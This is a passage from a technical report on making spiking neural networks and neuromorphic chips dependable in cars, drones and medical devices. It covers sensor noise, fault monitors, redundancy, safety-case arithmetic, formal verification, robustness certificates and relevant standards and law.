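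Noise spread over the whole sensor is harder to remove. If each pixel sends one false event every ten seconds, a sensor with 307,200 pixels produces about 31,000 events a second from an empty scene. In near-darkness, the network still receives plenty of input, but most of it can be noise.

Heat makes the noise worse because it increases leakage in the pixels' transistors. Leakage in silicon roughly doubles with every 10°C rise, so a camera behind a windscreen that warms from 20°C to 60°C might send about 16 times as many leakage events. If a network was trained on recordings made at room temperature, those recordings may not have contained that much noise. Tests would have to cover the sensor's full temperature range, using the same thresholds and filters as the finished device.

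Radiation can also add false events. *Neutron-Induced, Single-Event Effects on Neuromorphic Event-based Vision Sensor* (2021) describes testing an event camera in a neutron beam and explains that particle strikes can briefly corrupt a device's output. In *Radiation Induced Noise Resilience of Neuromorphic Architectures*, Roffe (2023) modelled this noise from earlier sensor experiments and applied the model to HOTS, a recognition method based on the time between events at neighbouring pixels. Roffe also ran HOTS on an FPGA board in a neutron beam at Los Alamos, which tested the processor as well as the effect of sensor noise, but described the measurements as preliminary.

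### Finding faults

Factories can spend only a few seconds testing each new chip, which is too short to run a complete set of test recordings. Engineers therefore look for a few inputs that reveal as many faults as possible. Recordings that the network classifies correctly but with low confidence work well, since even a small fault can change the answer. Adversarial examples are useful for the same reason.

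These methods still need tens to hundreds of inputs for high coverage (the share of possible faults that a test detects). With gesture recordings of 1.45 seconds, 100 inputs would take almost two and a half minutes. In 2025, Raptis and Stratigopoulos proposed a faster method that designs an input to activate every neuron and carry the effects of faults through to the output. The resulting test lasts about as long as a few ordinary recordings. Spyrou and colleagues describe its coverage as high, while established tests for conventional chips detect nearly 100 per cent of modelled faults.

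A device could store such a test and repeat it when idle. A car could run it at every start, but a fault that appeared on the road would then go unnoticed until the next start. Spyrou, El-Sayed and colleagues therefore designed a monitor that works continuously. A three-bit counter on each neuron counts output spikes and resets whenever an input spike arrives. A healthy neuron normally needs several input spikes for each output spike, so eight outputs without an input indicate saturation. In a quiet scene with one-millisecond steps, the counter would detect a saturated neuron within eight milliseconds.

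The monitor could fail in a busy scene on a digital chip, where a neuron fires at most once per step. If a neuron receives spikes from 100 others, each firing in 5 per cent of steps, it gets input in more than 99 per cent of steps, so the counter almost never reaches eight. Another design in the 2025 review avoids this problem by checking whether a neuron's potential stays above the threshold for more than two clock cycles, but neither monitor would detect a dead neuron.

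### Repair and its cost

Once a monitor finds a saturated neuron, one extra transistor per neuron can switch it off and stop it from wasting power. The circuit that distributes spikes can instead set the neuron's outgoing weights to zero. One such circuit can serve many neurons, but the faulty neuron keeps drawing power.

Disabling a faulty neuron is not enough in the output layer, where every neuron matters. Spyrou, El-Sayed and colleagues propose three copies of each output neuron and a majority vote among them, which corrects any single fault in the group, including a dead neuron. The output layer contains 0.57 per cent of the neurons in their N-MNIST network and 0.04 per cent in their gesture network, so the two extra copies would increase the number of neurons by about 1.1 and 0.1 per cent, respectively.

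Memory takes more hardware to protect. Triplicating ODIN's neuron and weight memory increased it from 36 to 108 kilobytes, while the logic grew by only about 5 per cent. Error-correcting memory needs less space than triplication, but it adds delay and power use. A common version adds 8 check bits to every 64 bits of data, or 12.5 per cent, and can correct one flipped bit in each group. It cannot correct two flips in the same group, so Alena recommends checking and correcting all the weight memory at regular intervals.

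On-chip learning can repair some damage without extra memory, though it increased the number of logic blocks on ODIN by 21 per cent. Nijsink and colleagues simulated 840 hours in the beam and found that a network that relearned every 120 hours tended to keep higher accuracy than one that did not. With intervals of 20 hours, they found little difference. At three relevant flips an hour, 840 hours would produce about 2,500 flips in 10,240 bits. That many flips would take more than 100 million years at sea level. Learning also changes the weights that developers tested, so error correction is probably the better choice for most safety-critical devices.

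Alena also suggests running the same input three times and comparing the answers. This needs no extra neurons but triples the processing time. During fast motion, the Delft drone's vision network would slow from 274 inferences a second to about 91, less than half the rate its controller used. Repetition works only for temporary errors, because a flipped bit in a stored weight affects all three runs the same way.

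Running three copies of the network side by side avoids the delay, but the drone-detection network would then need 15 Loihi 2 chips instead of five. Copies can also fail together from a shared cause, such as a faulty power supply or extreme temperature. Three copies on the Loihi aboard TechEdSat-13 would all have failed in the cold. A drone that has to stay in the air through such a failure needs a backup with a different processor and a separate power supply.

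## What would have to be shown before people rely on such a system?

Developers would have to show that the complete device, including the backup that takes over when the neuromorphic part fails, causes harm less often than a stated limit. Accuracy on a test dataset cannot show this. Existing mathematical proofs cover only small networks or tiny input changes, and only in software. No published spiking system appears to have a complete argument that it meets such a limit.

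A safety case is an argument in which engineers name a hazard, set an allowed failure rate, give evidence that the device meets it, and describe a fallback for the remaining failures.

### From a hazard to a failure rate

If a car uses an event camera and a spiking network to brake for pedestrians, one hazard is that the network misses a pedestrian and the car does not brake. Another is that the car brakes when it doesn't need to. Unnecessary braking needs its own limit because making a detector more sensitive usually causes more false alarms.

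Suppose, for illustration, that the maker allows one missed braking in 100 million hours of driving, and that a car needs to brake hard for a pedestrian once in 10,000 hours. The share of these emergencies that the network may miss is

(1 / 100,000,000) ÷ (1 / 10,000) = 1 / 10,000

A perfect score on the 264 gesture recordings would fall far short of this. At 95 per cent confidence, it would still allow a failure rate of about 1.1 per cent, over 100 times the limit. At that rate p, the chance of no failures in 264 independent tests, (1 − p)²⁶⁴, is 5 per cent. The recordings are also not fully independent, because only 29 people appear in the whole dataset and a network that fails on one person's gesture may fail on all of that person's recordings.

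To support a miss rate of one in 10,000, the maker would need about 30,000 independent emergencies without a miss. Testing through ordinary driving would take far longer. With a failure rate of λ per hour, the chance of no failures in t hours is e^(−λt). If the true rate were one failure in 100 million hours, this chance would fall to 5 per cent after about 300 million hours, or 34,000 years for one car. A fleet of 10,000 cars driving day and night would need more than three years. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 470 million hours. Changing the network's weights would restart the count unless the maker could show that the old results still applied.

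A second sensor makes the task easier. If the event camera system and a radar each miss one emergency in 100 and their failures are unrelated, both miss the same one only once in 10,000. About 300 failure-free tests of each system would support the one-in-100 rate. But if 5 per cent of each system's misses have a shared cause, such as a failing power supply, both miss about six in 10,000. Separate tests of the two systems cannot reveal shared causes, so the maker would have to look hard for them.

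### What average accuracy hides

Benchmark accuracy also does not show which inputs are fragile. Dikmen (2026), in *Aggregate accuracy conceals concentrated temporal vulnerability in a spiking speech classifier*, took 100 recordings of spoken commands and tried every possible way of moving a single event into a neighbouring 5-millisecond time bin, which produced 725,070 altered recordings.

Average accuracy rose slightly, from 84.00 to 84.54 per cent, because some shifts corrected mistakes. But shifts could also make the network misclassify 13 of the 84 recordings it had originally classified correctly. Five recordings accounted for 93 per cent of the harmful shifts. A delay of a few microseconds can move an event near the edge of a bin into the next one, so ordinary sensor noise could cause such a change.

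Gradient-guided searches missed some of the fragile recordings. Dikmen would have had to test 73 per cent of the possible shifts to find all 13 this way, so a failed attack is weak evidence that a recording is safe. In a separate comparison, two spiking networks had similar accuracy, but five times as many shifts changed one network's answers as the other's, a difference that a buyer who looked only at accuracy would have missed.

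### Formal verification

Formal verification checks that a property holds for every input in a defined set, not just for a sample of them. Spiking networks make this difficult. *Causal pieces* (2025) explains that when the set of input spikes that causes a neuron to fire changes, its output spike can jump to another time or disappear. The neuron in the earlier worked example behaved this way when it lost one of its three input spikes.

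One approach uses a constraint solver, a program that looks for values that satisfy a list of conditions. Engineers write each neuron's rule as a condition, describe the allowed inputs, and add the condition that the network gives a wrong answer. If the solver proves that no values satisfy all the conditions, no allowed input can cause a wrong answer. *SMT-Based Modeling and Verification of Spiking Neural Networks* applied this method to MNIST and to Iris, a small dataset of flower measurements.

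In *Towards Efficient Formal Verification of Spiking Neural Network*, Seong, Kim and Ko (2024) made the verification problem smaller by encoding each pixel as one spike, which comes earlier for brighter pixels. They checked whether moving one spike by one time step could change the network's answer. With 20 hidden neurons and five time steps, the solver took almost five hours on average to prove that no such move would change the answer for an MNIST image.

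They then replaced the solver with a program that runs the network on every allowed variant. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so there are at most 1,568 ways to move one spike by one step, and the same check took a fraction of a second. The program handled 512 hidden neurons and 256 time steps. When spikes could move by two steps in total, the number of variants rose to about 1.2 million and the check took 29 minutes per image. All 14 images passed, but one step out of 256 is a much smaller change than one step out of five.

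For a controller, it is more useful to show that its commands stay within safe limits. Gupta, Ghosh and colleagues checked this in *Configuring Safe Spiking Neural Controllers for Cyber-Physical Systems through Formal Verification* (2024). They used integer programming, which searches for the best or worst case allowed by a set of equations in which some variables must be whole numbers. They converted five conventional controllers into spiking ones and took the safe limits from the originals. Two passed, the larger of which had 50 hidden neurons. The other three, one for a single pendulum and two for adaptive cruise control, failed.

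Matching the original more closely on average did not guarantee safety. As the number of time steps for the single pendulum rose from 4 to 18, the average squared error fell by a factor of 39, but the output could still leave the safe range. The proofs also cover only one control command, so they do not show that a pendulum stays upright or that a car keeps its distance over time.

In *Modeling and Verification of Sigma Delta Neural Networks using Satisfiability Modulo Theory*, Das, Banerjee and Mohalik apply a constraint solver to networks that send only changes in value. Brehove and colleagues ran this type of network on Loihi 2, so the work is relevant to a real chip, although it is not a proof about the chip itself.

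Timed automata are better suited to questions about deadlines. A timed automaton is a set of states with clocks that control when the system can move from one state to another. A neuron might go from "accumulating" to "resting" when it fires, then back after two milliseconds. A program called a model checker explores every possible sequence of states. *Model based verification of spiking neural networks in cyber physical systems* (Pradhan, King and colleagues, 2023) used timed automata to verify 20 firing behaviours of the Izhikevich neuron. It also modelled two controllers, including one that makes a car follow another, and used both model checking and statistical verification, which estimates probabilities from sampled runs.

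Formally verifying a spiking network is difficult because the number of possible states grows exponentially with the number of neurons. If one neuron has 100 possible states, three have a million combinations and ten have 10²⁰. Zandian Jazi, De Maria and Leturc (2026), in *A Formal Tool for Verification of Probabilistic Spiking Neural Networks*, write that checking neurons with random firing becomes intractable beyond a handful. Their tool rounds the weights to a few levels, which cuts the number of states by a factor of about 17 per neuron, and they tested it on seven kinds of small circuit. *Probabilistic Modeling of Spiking Neural Networks with Contract-Based Verification* (2025) instead proposes proving properties of small circuits and combining them, but still relies on simulation for large networks.

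### Certified robustness

A robustness certificate guarantees that no input change below a certain size alters the network's answer. Interval bounds are one way to calculate it. In the worked example, suppose the spikes at steps 1 and 3 are certain but the one at step 2 may not arrive. The potential at step 3 then lies between 0.724 and 1.084. Because the threshold of 1 is inside this range, the calculation has to treat the output spike as uncertain too. Uncertainty can spread from layer to layer until the bounds allow every answer.

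Liang, Xu and colleagues used such bounds mainly for training in *Toward Robust Spiking Neural Network Against Adversarial Perturbation*. On 300 N-MNIST recordings, this training reduced the error rate under one attack from 49 to 12 per cent but raised the error rate on unaltered recordings from 1.3 to 4.3 per cent. The bounds apply only after someone has chosen which input positions are uncertain, and Liang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot guarantee robustness against every choice. An N-MNIST recording with ten time steps has 23,120 positions, so there are about 10³⁷ ways to choose ten of them.

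Randomised smoothing handles larger networks. It runs the network on many randomly altered copies of an input and takes the most common answer. Mukhoty, AlQuabeh and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness for Rate Encoded Spiking Neural Networks*, noticed that random spike coding already supplies the alterations. If the most common answer has a probability of at least p, it cannot change as long as the brightness changes, added up over all pixels, stay below

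(p − 0.5) / (T × 3^(T − 1))

where T is the number of time steps and brightness runs from 0 to 1. With four steps, the divisor is 108. A change of one grey level in one pixel is 1/255, so p has to be at least 0.924 to cover it. At a limit just above this, the method certified the correct answer for 37 per cent of CIFAR-10 images. With eight steps the divisor is 17,496, and the certificate cannot cover even one grey level.

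The attacks described earlier could change every value in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255, a total change about 23,000 times the certified amount. Each certificate also needs more than 100 runs of the network, so producing one for every decision would cancel the energy advantage. Each certificate has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong and applies to the brightness of still images, not to events.

The table compares the methods. Every result is for a software model, and none covers a chip.

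| Method | Property checked | Largest network reported |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint solver (Seong and colleagues) | Answer stays the same when one spike moves by one step | 20 hidden neurons |
| Exhaustive search (Seong and colleagues) | Same, for up to two steps in total | 512 hidden neurons |
| Integer programming (Gupta and colleagues) | Command stays within a safe range | 50 hidden neurons |
| Timed automata (Pradhan and colleagues) | Firing behaviour and timing | Two controllers, size not given |
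| Probabilistic model checking (Zandian Jazi and colleagues) | Chance that a neuron fires or stays silent | Small circuits |
| Interval bounds (Liang and colleagues) | Range of outputs for chosen uncertain inputs | Four layers, two of them convolutional |
| Randomised smoothing (Mukhoty and colleagues) | Answer stays the same after a tiny brightness change | ResNet-34 type, for photographs |

Even a valid robustness certificate may be weak evidence of safety. *When Certificates Fail* (2026), which concerns models for neural interfaces, warns that a model can be certified and still fail at its task. For example, a detector that always answered "no seizure" would be perfectly robust because its output never changes, but it would miss every seizure.

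*Perception with Guarantees* (2026) comes closer to what a vehicle needs. From an event-camera image of a vehicle sign, its method calculates a range of positions and angles guaranteed to contain the true one. The range contained the true one in all 138 real images. The guarantee assumes that noise affects at most 1 per cent of the pixels, a limit the researchers set by experiment, so a strobe or a hot sensor could invalidate it. The test provides evidence about event-camera images but not about neuromorphic chips.

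### Does the chip match the model?

A proof about a software model applies to a chip only if the two behave alike, and one reason they may differ is that the chip rounds the weights. If a chip stores weights in steps of 0.01, each weight can be off by up to 0.005. For a neuron with 100 active inputs, these errors could add up to 0.5, half the threshold in the worked example, though they usually cancel in part.

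Zandian Jazi and colleagues show that rounding can stop a neuron from firing when it should, or make it fire when it should not. On their coarsest scale, a weight of 80 and a threshold of 80 become 2 and 3, so a spike that should make the neuron fire no longer does. Two weights of 50 should not reach a threshold of 120, but each weight becomes 2 and the threshold becomes 4, so the neuron fires. The team also proved that these errors happen only within a calculable distance of the threshold. Developers can avoid the problem by verifying the network with the exact whole numbers that the chip will store.

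On some chips, the order in which spikes arrive can determine whether a neuron fires. Suppose a neuron with a potential of 0.8 receives two almost simultaneous spikes with weights of +0.4 and −0.4. If the chip adds up all input before checking the threshold, the potential stays at 0.8 and the neuron doesn't fire. If the chip checks after every spike and the positive one arrives first, the potential reaches 1.2 and the neuron fires.

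TrueNorth and Loihi avoid most of this uncertainty because all their cores finish each time step before the next begins, even though their circuits work asynchronously within a step. IBM designed TrueNorth to match its software simulator spike for spike. Speck and many analog chips have no shared time step, so tiny delays can change the order of spikes and possibly the network's output. A proof for such a chip would have to cover every order that could occur.

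A chip and its simulation can produce different outputs even when they use the same time steps. In the Delft landing experiment, the output neurons on Loihi and in the simulation differed about 0.3 per cent of the time. Software alone can also give different answers for the same recordings. Dikmen found that changing the order of recordings in a batch changed 531 of 9,981 answers, because part of the program let recordings in the same batch affect one another. After a correction, the order no longer affected the answers.

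Developers would need to fix one software version as the reference, then replay thousands of recordings on the chip. If the chip uses shared time steps, they could compare every output spike with the reference. On a fully asynchronous chip, they would have to replay each recording many times, at different temperatures and supply voltages, and report how often the answer varied. Sorrentino and colleagues classify security studies by whether the evidence comes from simulation, an FPGA, a fabricated chip or physical measurement, and developers could label the evidence in a safety case the same way.

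### Protections for the complete device

A second sensor should fail for different reasons than the event camera. Gehrig and Scaramuzza tested an event camera alongside an ordinary camera on recorded driving, but they were aiming for speed rather than a backup for a failed sensor. A safety test would blind or flood the event camera and measure how often the other sensor still detected pedestrians. The Delft flights used a motion-capture failsafe that would not be available outdoors.

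A heartbeat is a regular signal that shows whether a silent sensor is still working. If the chip sends one every 50 milliseconds and the car reacts after two missed signals, a car moving at 50 kilometres an hour travels about 1.4 metres before it reacts. A simple counter is not enough, because the circuit that sends it may keep working after the neurons fail. Feeding the chip a short known pattern and checking its output would be better. Combined with the blinking lamp described earlier, this would test the path from lens to output. No published test of this combination on a neuromorphic system is known.

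Limits on the event rate have more support. *Pushing the boundaries of event subsampling in event-based video classification using CNNs* (2024) reports that a conventional network stayed accurate with far fewer events, so discarding some need not ruin the result. The Delft drone flew with a cap equal to 72,000 events a second. A device should also respond when the rate is unusual. *Rate as a Feature, Not a Nuisance* (2026) measured a 26-fold spread in event rates within N-Caltech101 and found that a network trained to use the rate became much less accurate when the rate fell far outside the training range. That network was not spiking, and there appears to be no test of a complete spiking system under a deliberate flood of events.

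Signed updates are routine in other electronics. On a neuromorphic chip, the signature has to cover the thresholds, leak settings and routing tables as well as the weights. The device should also reject older signed versions with known faults.

The last protection is a simple fallback controller that engineers can verify completely. A separate monitor compares the network's commands with fixed limits and switches to the fallback when a command falls outside them. The ranges from Gupta and colleagues could serve as these limits, and a few lines of conventional code would enforce them for a network of any size. But a command within the limits can still be wrong, such as gentle braking when the car needs to stop. The Delft team flew a hand-tuned controller as an alternative to the trained one, but did not report switching to it automatically after a fault. Tests would need to trigger the switch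 in mid-flight or at speed, because the handover itself can cause an accident.

### Standards and law

For road vehicles, ISO 26262 (2018) covers hazards from faulty electronics. It ranks them from A to D by how severe the harm would be, how often the situation arises and whether the driver could prevent it. For level D, a common target is fewer than one dangerous random hardware failure in 100 million hours. That target does not cover a working network that misreads the scene, which falls under ISO 21448 (2022). ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) adds guidance on AI, including training data and monitoring in use. ISO/SAE 21434 (2021) covers cybersecurity and requires a threat analysis, which for an event camera should include flashing lights.

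Aviation is stricter, requiring that a catastrophic failure on a large passenger aircraft occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. In 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published guidance on machine learning that assists or works with people. It covers only models that stop learning before approval, so it would exclude a chip that learned in flight. EASA began consulting on formal rules in November 2025. SAE ARP6983, a process standard for AI in aircraft that SAE is developing with the European body EUROCAE, was still a draft in 2025. The EASA rules and the SAE draft may have changed during 2026.

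For medical devices, the requirements depend on the possible harm. European law puts active implants in the highest risk class, so an outside body must assess them. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration lets a manufacturer seek advance approval for specified changes to an AI model, under guidance it finalised in December 2024. A seizure detector that adapts to its wearer could qualify for this, as long as the manufacturer defined the permitted changes and tests beforehand.

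The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, defines AI without regard to the type of network, so it can cover spiking ones. An AI system that is a safety component of a medical device counts as high-risk if the device needs outside assessment. The Act requires such systems to resist errors, poisoned training data and adversarial examples, and mentions backup systems as one way to do this. In the original text, these duties apply to medical devices from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as August 2028. For cars and aircraft, the requirements come mainly through separate vehicle and aviation laws.

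None of these documents appears to contain requirements specific to spiking networks or event-driven sensors. The general duties still apply, but the developer and the assessor would have to agree on what those duties mean for this technology. For example, they would have to decide how many lighting conditions and event rates the tests must cover, and how much an asynchronous chip's outputs may vary between identical runs.
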